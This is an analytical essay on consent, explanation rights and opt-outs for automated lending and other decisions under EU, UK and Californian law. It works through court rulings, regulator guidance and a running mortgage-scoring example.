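Nouwens and colleagues report that a standardized privacy "nutrition label" designed by Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues helped people find information more quickly and accurately. Nissenbaum objects that such a label removes the details that matter. This objection is weaker for automated decisions, because most of the material facts, such as the error rate, take only a line each. If every lender printed these facts in the same place, applicants could compare lenders.

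Layered notices put the essentials first and the details behind a link. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, 93.1% of interactions never went beyond the first page, so few people are likely to see a fact on the second layer. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) cite an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of the 64 people given a link to a policy agreed without opening it. People who saw the 451-word policy directly on the screen spent close to a minute on it. That is long enough to read about 250 words, so the lender's half-page notice has a fair chance of being read if it appears directly above the box.

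A banner's position also affects how many people respond. On the German shopping site, 37.1% of visitors responded to a banner at the bottom left of the screen, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. How often people see banners may matter less. Farronato and colleagues showed them at most once every ten minutes to half of their participants and at most once an hour to the rest, and found no significant difference in their choices.

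Farronato and colleagues calculated that the largest gain would come from abolishing most of the notices. If people set their preference once in the browser, they would be $3.70 a week better off than with the best possible banner on every site, mainly because they would save time. In the survey, 62.4% said they preferred this kind of control. A similar setting could let someone say once that she wants a human to decide on her loans and job applications, but she wouldn't learn from it how a particular lender's model treats people who have just changed jobs.

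A mortgage lender could combine the measures that have some evidence behind them. It could put a short, plainly worded notice above two equally visible buttons, one for the software and one for the employee, with neither selected in advance. It could then ask one question, such as "Will a person read your application if you choose the software?", and show the notice again to anyone who answers yes. This would catch mistakes like the one half of the people in Farronato and colleagues' study made about closing a banner. The lender could ask a similar question about the grounds for the decision only if it knew the right answer.

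## Consent and explanation in European law

The European Union's GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, but allows them with the person's explicit consent. It also requires organisations that make such decisions, such as lenders, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules tie consent only loosely to understanding how the software decides, because the strongest duty to explain applies after the decision.

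### When software alone may decide

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22(2) lists three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
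- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, the organisation generally also needs explicit consent to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

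Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22(1) bans automated decisions or only lets people object to them. If it is a ban, the lender must fit one of the exceptions before it runs the software. If it is a right that people have to invoke, the lender may run the software on everyone who hasn't objected. The word "right" supports the second reading, but a lender that could go ahead until someone objected would hardly need explicit consent from everyone else. However, the exceptions can also be read as a list of cases in which an objection fails, so the text alone doesn't settle the matter.

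The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in December 2023 that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. In that case, a lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might not have been able to get an explanation, because the agency would not have owed her one and the lender would not have known enough to give one.

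The contract exception may not help the lender in the running example. The EU's data protection regulators adopted guidelines in 2018 under which automation isn't "necessary" if the organisation could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. This lender has an employee assess any applicant who asks. Unless it can show that its employees couldn't assess all the applications, it probably needs explicit consent.

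### What makes consent informed in law

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Explicit consent also requires an express statement, such as a ticked box beside a sentence saying what the person agrees to. The loan applicant's consent can be free because she can have the employee decide instead. A benefits office would find it harder to rely on consent, because the recitals discourage this where the parties are clearly unequal, especially if one is a public authority.

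The regulators have described "informed" in two ways. The European Data Protection Board, their joint body, adopted guidelines on consent in 2020 that list the minimum an organisation must tell a person: who is responsible, what the data are for, which data it will use, and that she can withdraw her consent. Where relevant, it must also tell her about automated decision-making and the risks of sending data abroad. All of this is disclosure and fits on half a page. The 2018 guidelines go further and require an organisation that relies on consent for profiling to show that people "understand exactly what they are consenting to". A lender could hardly show that with a ticked box, since few people read what they accept.

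In *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies, the Court of Justice rejected pre-ticked boxes and held that users must be able to work out easily what their consent will lead to and understand how the cookies function. It meant how long the cookies last and whether other companies can read them, not the code. If the same approach applies to scoring, an applicant needs to know the features of the system that matter to her, which is close to the requirement that she know the main grounds.

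Articles 13 and 14 separately require organisations to inform people about the logic of automated decisions. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Under the 2020 guidelines, consent can be informed even if the request for it leaves out some of what these articles require, as long as the organisation provides the rest elsewhere, such as in its privacy notice. One could argue that the applicant's consent is invalid if the lender fails to meet its duty under Articles 13 and 14, but that goes further than the guidelines.

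A lender that gives a poor explanation in its privacy notice may therefore break the law without invalidating the applicant's consent. Millum and Bromwich similarly separate what one party must disclose from what the other must understand. But the guidelines are written on the assumption that the missing information is available somewhere. If the lender has no meaningful account of its model's logic, a court could still find that the applicant was not informed.

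### The dispute over a right to explanation

Under Recital 71, people should be able to obtain an explanation of a decision reached after an automated assessment. Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't create rights on their own, and the binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3) doesn't include an explanation. The phrase "the logic involved" appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15, the last of which lets people request access to their data.

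Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. A notice that people receive before a decision can only explain the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words as the articles about notices and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they thought it also gave people only a general explanation. The drafting history supported them too. The European Parliament had wanted explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in a recital, which is not binding. They concluded that people had a limited right to be informed about the system.

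Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at minimum to exercise her rights under the GDPR. They also doubted the sharp distinction between a system and its decisions. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone with a full account of the model and her own data can work out why she got her result. This is true of a scorecard that adds up five weights. With a model of 400 decision trees, however, working through the calculation would only give the applicant the score she already knew.

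### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the EU took up the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the Court calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets meant it did not have to say more. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient. That ruling was final, but the Vienna city authorities refused to enforce it. They said the company had done enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling.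 CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to explain to her.

There were clear signs that the explanation was false. The information CK had received, including the score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment the operator actually used had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. CK could not have learned from the explanation what to challenge, because it described a result that should have got her the contract.

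The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

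The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, but the complexity of the operations doesn't relieve the organisation of its duty to explain. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the actual result and why this differed from the one it had sent to CK.

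An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't fix the outcome in advance.

Selbst and Powles were therefore right about Article 15. The Court gave much the same reason as they did, that people can't properly contest a decision or give their view of it unless they understand what led to it. But this is a reason to explain a decision after the organisation makes it. The judgment doesn't discuss what CK would have needed to know to consent to the assessment, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's point about timing still holds for consent.

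### When no faithful explanation is concise

An account of the procedure "actually applied" is faithful, and a concise and intelligible one is presumably simple. The Court therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and simple, as premise 3 does. A printout of 400 trees would fail because it isn't concise, and the leaflet about "main factors" because it isn't true. The Court didn't address what happens if nobody can write such an explanation.

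On a strict reading, a lender that can't explain its model in this way can't lawfully use it to make such decisions. The holding about complexity supports this reading, since an organisation that could claim that explanation was impossible would still be using complexity as an excuse. Lenders would then have to look for the readable models that Rudin recommends. They couldn't use theorems about explanation as a defence, because those theorems don't show that any particular lending model lacks a short and accurate description. But the strict reading would turn a right of access into a ban on some kinds of software, and the Court would presumably have said so if it meant that.

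A lenient reading relies on another sentence in the judgment, which requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the organisation used. The lender could meet this requirement by listing its 30 facts, however complicated the model. But the list wouldn't tell the woman who has just changed jobs whether the change counted against her. This reading also fits badly with the Court's reasoning, because a person who knows only which data were used doesn't understand the reasons for the result. CK already knew that the company had used socio-demographic data about her, and the Court still required an explanation of how the company had reached its result.

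The Court suggested a third possibility, which was that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the lender could tell the loan applicant that three more months in her job would have been enough. That would be true and take a few seconds to read, however many trees the model had.

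This largely solves the problem for a single refusal. The lender still has to choose which changes to mention. It could list the effect of changing each of the 30 facts separately in a page or two, but some facts may matter only in combination, and there are 435 pairs. The applicant also doesn't learn whether the lender was right to count her time in the job. As Günther and colleagues showed, a counterfactual on its own may not reveal how the model treats anyone else, or how it would treat her in two years.

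A person in CK's position also can't check the answer. If Dun & Bradstreet had calculated its counterfactual from the "equal weighting" account instead of the assessment it actually used, the result would have been short and clear but false. To check it, someone with access to the model has to run the altered application. The GDPR lets regulators demand the information they need for such a check, but they can't do this for every €10 phone contract.

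The suggestion doesn't help with consent, because the applicant ticks the box before there is a result. The nearest equivalent at that point is a general statement, such as the share of past decisions that changed when the lender reran them with a more recent job start date. The Court neither required nor ruled out such a statement.

### What the Dutch regulator would require before a decision

The Court observed that the duties to inform people in advance and the right of access form a whole. This suggests that a notice given before the decision should also be accurate and concise, but it gives little guidance on what the notice should contain.

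The Dutch data protection authority has tried to fill this gap. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes a draft that the authority published on 21 April 2026. The authority took comments until 26 May, so a final version may differ. The draft separates two explanations:

| | General explanation | Individual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When | Usually before the decision, for example while the person fills in the form | After the decision |
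| Who starts | The organisation, without being asked | The person, by asking |
| Content | Every category of data the software may use, and how much the factors count overall | The data used in her case, their weight in it, the main steps and scores, and how the data relate to the decision |

The general explanation is the one that matters for consent. It goes further than the 2020 guidelines on consent because the lender would have to say how much each factor counts, as well as which data it uses. This is close to a duty to disclose the main grounds before the applicant decides whether to consent.

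For complex models, the Dutch authority suggests naming the factors that played an important role, such as income and loan size, or saying how the data would have to change for a different outcome. It warns that organisations may have to add further information, which matters when a model's factors interact. In the 400-tree model, time in the job might rank tenth overall but determine the outcome for people who have just changed jobs. The lender could report the overall weights correctly and still give such an applicant the false belief that her new job hardly matters.

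The draft also advises against words like "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. This is good advice for a company that writes "we may use your purchase history" when it always does. But "a new job may count against you" accurately describes a model that lowers the scores of some people in new jobs but not others. The lender could be more precise, and avoid the word, by reporting how many past decisions were reversed when the applicant's job start date was changed to a more recent one.

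The authority recommends a short overview with a link to the details. The overview would say that software makes the decision, what is at stake, which data matter most and what rights the person has. Few people follow such links, so most applicants would base their consent on the overview alone. Under the draft, organisations should consider explanation when they design a system, including when they choose explanation techniques for the model. A lender that waits until it has built its 400 trees may be unable to write the overview.

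### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws give people a right to an explanation in particular fields. Under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether she can repay. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

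The right in Article 18(8) is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because the assessment need only involve automated processing, so it covers a lender whose employee makes the final decision after looking at a score. However, the directive doesn't apply to mortgages. Mortgage applicants must rely on the GDPR, although they have more need to know the grounds than someone buying a washing machine on credit. An older directive on mortgages requires lenders to tell rejected applicants if the decision was based on automated processing, but not to explain it.

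The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more kinds of decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sets out its duties to explain. Companies that develop high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, must document the design and tell the organisations that buy them how to interpret the outputs. Under Article 86, an organisation that bases a decision on such a system must give the person affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Article 86 will probably be used mainly where a human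 makes the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act will probably have no practical effect before December 2027. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both Article 86 and most duties concerning high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then amended the Act. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes the compromise behind the amendment, under which the duties for credit scoring, recruitment and the other listed uses start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date apparently hasn't changed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter.

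Sovrano and colleagues also rated common explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the Act seems to require. Exact SHAP values got 5 both for naming only facts that influenced the output and for not missing any, while LIME got 2 for each. DiCE, which produces counterfactuals, got 5 for naming only relevant facts but 1 for stability, so two very similar applicants might receive quite different advice. Sovrano and colleagues based the ratings on their reading of the literature, and the ratings only compare the methods with one another. They warn that a high score doesn't prove that an explanation complies with the law. SHAP values can be uninformative even when they are faithful.

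| Rule | When the applicant gets the explanation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Without asking, usually before the decision | The logic in general, and what the decision could mean for her |
| GDPR, Article 15 | When she asks | How the software used her data to reach its result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | When she asks, after the assessment | The assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision |
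| AI Act, Article 86 | When she asks, after the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Only Articles 13 and 14 reliably give her anything before she ticks the box, and what they require is the least specific.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other laws. Its purpose is to cut businesses' compliance costs, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission's version of Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that organisations may make such decisions if one of the same three conditions holds: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

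The change from "forbidden unless" to "allowed only if" may have limited effect, since both permit exactly the same decisions, but it could influence how courts handle doubtful cases. The Commission's change to the contract exception would have a more direct effect, because automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

The proposal would probably remove the need for consent for the lender in the example. At present the contract exception is doubtful because an employee can assess applications. Under the proposal, that would no longer count against the lender, so it could drop the tick box and assess everyone automatically. The applicant could still ask for human intervention and contest a refusal, but the GDPR would no longer give her a choice at the start. The lawfulness of the decision would then no longer depend on her informed consent.

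Member state governments, negotiating in the Council, have resisted the new form of Article 22 more than this practical change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains an April 2026 compromise text that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions. But a recital in the same text says that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to make the decision. Recitals guide courts without binding them, so the lender would have a good argument but less certainty than under the Commission's wording.

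The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the position's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22, and the April text was only a draft. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states also rejected a central browser setting for cookie choices, like the one in Farronato and colleagues' calculations.

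The package would also affect the right that CK used, which lets people obtain individual explanations by requesting access to their data. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse requests, or charge for them, if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might raise this objection when a worker requests her data to prepare a claim. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute which concludes that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The package would affect advance notice less. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Arendt, explains that a new exemption from the duty to inform people would cover only low-risk processing and would exclude profiling.

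None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only once Parliament has a position. In October, Rudl reported that this was due in February 2027. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party. For now the existing Article 22 applies, and a lender that could have an employee make the decision still has good reason to ask for consent before letting software decide alone.

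## Opt-outs and the human alternative

A loan applicant may be unable to give informed consent to a model of 400 decision trees, but she can refuse it and ask for an employee to decide instead. A legislator who has given up on informed consent could guarantee that choice with an opt-out.

### Refusing without understanding

A person needs less knowledge to refuse an automated decision than to consent to one, because ignorance can invalidate a waiver and refusing waives nothing. A loan applicant may refuse because she distrusts banks or because her brother had a bad experience, and the lender must accept her refusal either way.

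A person who turns down the software accepts an employee's assessment instead, so she has to compare the two to refuse wisely. She can do this if she knows how often each makes mistakes, how long each takes and what each ignores, none of which requires an explanation of the model.

This argument covers only people who refuse, since an applicant's silence is as uninformed as a ticked box. But an opt-out can still give her a fair chance to avoid the software, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that such chances matter even to people who don't take them. Someone who could easily have avoided a burden has a weaker complaint about bearing it. On this view, the lender doesn't have to show that silent applicants agreed to anything, only that they had a good opportunity to refuse. That requires at least the following:

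- The applicant knows in advance that software will decide.
- The person who decides instead can reach a different result.
- Choosing that person doesn't cost her money or a delay she can't afford, and nobody holds the choice against her.
- She can refuse before the software has done any harm.

The last condition fails if, for example, she discovers the opt-out only after a refusal has gone on her credit record.

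### Comparing the software with the employee

Suppose the software answers loan applications at once and wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants who would repay, while the employee takes three weeks and wrongly refuses 15%. An applicant who would repay should then choose the software, unless something sets her apart from the others.

The woman who missed three payments while in hospital is different, because the employee will read her doctor's letter and the software can't. Say the loan is worth 100 to her today but only 90 in three weeks, since the seller of the car she wants may not wait:

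value of choosing the software = (1 − her risk of a wrong refusal) × 100

value of choosing the employee = 0.85 × 90 = 76.5

She should choose the employee if the software has more than a 23.5% chance of wrongly refusing her. She can't know the exact chance, but three missed payments could easily make it that high. The letter probably also improves her chances with the employee, which would lower the 23.5% threshold.

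The lender could also let the software decide first and have the employee review its refusals. Of 100 people who would repay, 90 would get their loans at once. If the employee approved only three of the other ten, the average value would be 92.7, compared with 90 for the software alone and 76.5 for the employee alone. Most applicants would therefore do better with a review after a refusal than with a right to avoid the software. The exceptions are people harmed by the first refusal and people who object to being judged by software at all.

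### When opting out counts against people

People with troubled records have more reason to avoid the software, so a lender may learn something from the fact that someone opted out. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 600 of them ask for the employee:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Share who would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the employee | 450 | 150 | 25% |
| Stayed with the software | 8,550 | 850 | 9% |

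If the lender notices this, it may mark down everyone who opts out, including the 450 who would repay. Some of those 450 will then decide that the employee isn't worth the penalty. If 300 of them go back to the software, half of the 300 people who remain would not repay, which gives the lender more reason to mark them down. In 2011 the legal scholar Scott Peppet described a similar process as "unraveling," in which everyone else's silence starts to look suspicious once people with good records gain by disclosing them.

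This can happen without anyone intending it. If the training data record how each person applied, the learning program will use that fact like any other that predicts repayment.

A rule could forbid lenders to use a past opt-out in any decision or to share it. But the employee who reviews the files would still know that every applicant whose file reaches her has opted out. The lender could hide this by mixing in copies of files that the software has already decided. With 1,400 random copies added to the 600 requests, about 14% of the files would belong to people who would not repay, and the employee couldn't tell which applicants had asked for her. No one would wait longer because of the copies. The lender would also see how the employee and the software judge the same people, which would help it give applicants a fair comparison of the two.

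### California's opt-out

From 1 January 2027, many businesses in California must offer an opt-out when they use software without real human involvement to grant or deny loans, housing, education, work or healthcare. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, sets out the duties in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026).

Before collecting a person's data for this purpose, the business must tell her which decision the software will make, which kinds of information affect the output, how to opt out, and how it will make the decision if she opts out. It may put the details behind a link and leave out trade secrets. The notice doesn't have to include error rates or waiting times, so an applicant could receive a complete notice and still be unable to compare the software with the employee.

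The rules on refusing are stricter. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, can't make the person open an account to do so, and must wait 12 months before asking her to change her mind. If she opts out before the processing starts, the business must not start it, and if she opts out later, it must stop within 15 business days.

The regulations also prohibit retaliation and count different treatment of someone because she used her rights as discrimination. The business must keep records of requests but can't use them for unrelated purposes. Together these provisions seem to rule out lowering someone's score because she opted out. The regulations do allow a difference in price or service that is reasonably related to the value of the person's data. A lender that charged $40 for the employee's assessment might try to rely on this exception, but the $40 would reflect the cost of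 the employee's time, not the value of the data.

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if one of three exceptions applies:

- It lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.
- It uses the software solely to judge how well someone would perform in a job or course, for hiring or admission.
- It uses the software solely to assign work or set pay.

The exceptions for hiring, admission, work and pay also require that the software serve its purpose and not discriminate unlawfully. The comparison above suggests that the appeal exception may benefit most applicants. But the business has 45 days to answer an appeal and can extend this to 90 days. Someone buying a house may lose it in that time.

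As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make most of their money by selling or sharing data. They don't cover public authorities. The underlying statute also exempts data already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants, so the applicant in the running example might have no opt-out in California even though the regulations list lending.

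Colorado's new law starts on the same day. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it also covers insurance and public benefits, and it applies to software that merely influences a human's decision. But in its advance notice, an organisation has to disclose little more than that it uses such software, and most of the detail comes after an unfavourable decision.

### Review after the decision in the UK

The UK has moved away from letting people refuse automated decisions in advance. Its version of the GDPR used to prohibit automated decisions with serious effects, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since 5 February 2026 it has generally permitted them, subject to safeguards. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

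Under the new rules, the organisation must inform people about such decisions and offer much the same safeguards as in the EU, including human intervention on request. A British lender can therefore run its software on every applicant, even if an employee is free to assess them, and involve her only when someone objects to the result. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, Public Law Project objected that this removes an existing right for all decisions that don't use sensitive data. The loss may be small for an applicant who can get a quick and serious review, but it is larger for someone who doesn't know she can ask for one or whose reviewer simply repeats the score.

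The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on draft guidance between March and May 2026, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming in November. The draft covers decisions that matter a great deal to some people and little to others, such as freezing a bank account. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, it encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart. A frozen account may be a nuisance to someone with savings elsewhere but leave someone else unable to buy food, and the bank often won't know which customer is which.

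### Awareness and use

A right to refuse is of little use to people who have never heard of it. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about two in five people in the EU had heard of a right to have a say when decisions are automated, while about two in three knew they could ask to see their data. People who have heard of the right also need to realise that software is making the decision.

In California, businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million consumers a year must publish how many requests to opt out of automated decisions they received, granted and denied. The figures for 2027, the first year of the new duties, are due by 1 July 2028. The businesses don't have to publish how many people received the notice, so readers won't be able to tell whether 5,000 requests came from one in ten of those people or one in 2,000.

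A low opt-out rate would also be hard to interpret. People may prefer the software, or they may leave the default in place without thinking, as website visitors did with ticked cookie boxes. A lender could test this by requiring a random sample of applicants to choose between two equally prominent buttons. If 30% of them chose the employee but only 2% of other applicants opted out, about 28% of applicants would be leaving the default in place even though they would choose the employee if asked.

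### Doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considered four grounds for such a right: the accuracy of decisions across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or individual, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none justifies a general right. He thought that in most cases a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would deal better with concerns about fairness, privacy and discrimination.

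The loan figures illustrate his point about accuracy. If the law required the employee to decide every application, the employee would reject 15% of the people who would repay, compared with 10% for the software. But this objection is much weaker against an opt-out than against a requirement, because the woman with the doctor's letter can choose the employee while everyone else stays with the software.

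Offering the option also has drawbacks. Some people will choose the employee because they overestimate human judgement, and will do worse. The lender could also have spent the employee's salary on improving the software for everyone. These drawbacks seem acceptable for mortgages, where applicants are few and a wrong refusal is serious, but they are harder to justify for a loan to buy a washing machine.

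Huq's alternative would not help the woman with the letter either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it scores at 70% repay. Such a model can still be wrong about everyone whose missed payments had an innocent cause that isn't in its data.

### Reviewers who defer to the software

People who choose a human may get one who merely confirms the score. Suppose the employee sees the software's answer and always follows it. She would then wrongly refuse 10% instead of 15% of the people who would repay, so her decisions would be more accurate on average. But her applicants would wait three weeks for an answer they could have had at once, and the woman with the letter would lose the only benefit she was waiting for.

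Researchers disagree about how common such deference is. PPC Land (2025) describes a consultation document in which the Dutch data protection authority warned that people accept software's output too quickly and ignore their own knowledge. The authority cited a British study in which London police officers overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition by a factor of about three. But Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that people don't defer to algorithms more than to experts, though they can defer too much to experts as well.

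Turki describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's software flagged them for suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. No one had heard their side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

Regulators have begun to say what a proper review involves. Under the ICO's draft, as Burges Salmon summarises it in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a human counts as meaningfully involved only if she:

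- reviews the decision before the organisation applies it,
- can change it,
- considers the relevant data, and
- has enough training to understand the system's logic and limits.

A person must review every decision, since spot checks leave some people with no review. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations currently apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

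The training requirement raises the original problem again, because the employee can't follow 400 trees any better than the applicant can. She does have more time, though, and will see many cases. The lender could teach her to look more carefully at the kinds of applications the model tends to get wrong, such as those from people who have just changed jobs, but it would first have to identify them.

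The Dutch authority suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject the software's output. Suppose the employee reviews 200 refusals and reverses four. The software may have been right about nearly all the others, or she may have barely looked at them, so the authority also suggests planting errors. If the lender adds an extra zero to the debts in 20 files and she misses 15 of them, she is not really reviewing the files. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the authority published its guidelines that July, after companies and experts responded to the consultation.

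When someone has opted out, the lender can more simply keep its employee from deferring to the score by not showing it. California's rules don't make clear whether the employee may see it. A business may not use the automated technology to process the data of someone who has refused it, but the definition of that technology excludes software whose output a qualified human properly reviews, so a lender might argue that its employee may still consult the model. An employee who does see the score should at least write down her own view first because, as the Dutch authority warned, people often base later decisions on what they see first.

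### Whether human reasons are more faithful

The applicant may want the employee because a person can explain herself, but people's accounts of their own decisions can be wrong too. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had picked a face they had rejected, and some cited features that only that face had.

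In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues argue against holding software to a stricter standard of transparency than people, relying on evidence that human decisions are opaque too. People justify what they do by citing beliefs and aims, not events in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of software should work at a similar level, and that regulators ask too much if they demand an account of its inner structure.

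In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency, arguing that algorithms should meet higher standards than people in two kinds of situation. (This is not the Günther who worked on explanation cards.)

Zerilli and colleagues are right that the employee's reasons may be no more faithful than the software's. But there are other grounds for asking more of the software. An employee with a prejudice against people who change jobs affects only the applications she handles, and a colleague may judge the same applicant differently. A model with the same flaw affects every applicant at every lender that buys it. People also have a rough idea of what a loan officer considers, but not of what a model considers. And the lender can rerun a model on thousands of altered applications, which it can't do with an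 employee, so it can more easily meet a demand for more evidence about the model.

This dispute matters less for refusing an automated decision than for consenting to one. The applicant doesn't have to believe that the employee will give truer reasons. She may choose the employee because the employee reads letters, asks questions and can hear her answer before deciding.

### Refusing an employer, the state or the only lender

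The philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. By that test, people can have a formal right to opt out and still have no voluntary choice.

Suppose a benefits office lets claimants choose between an immediate decision by software and a decision by an official in three weeks. A claimant with savings can choose freely, but one with no money for food accepts the software because she can't wait. Her acceptance is not voluntary, even though both claimants saw the same notice and the same two buttons. The office could change this by paying her a provisional amount while the official looks at her claim. A clearer explanation of the software would not help, because she would still be unable to wait three weeks for money.

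If three employees out of 200 refuse to let software assign their shifts, their manager knows who they are, and they may expect him to hold it against them when he decides on promotions. A ban on retaliation helps only if they can prove why he passed them over. The lender can hide opt-outs among copies of other files, but a small workplace has no similar way to hide them. An employer could protect these three by having a person assign everyone's shifts, but then employees would no longer choose individually.

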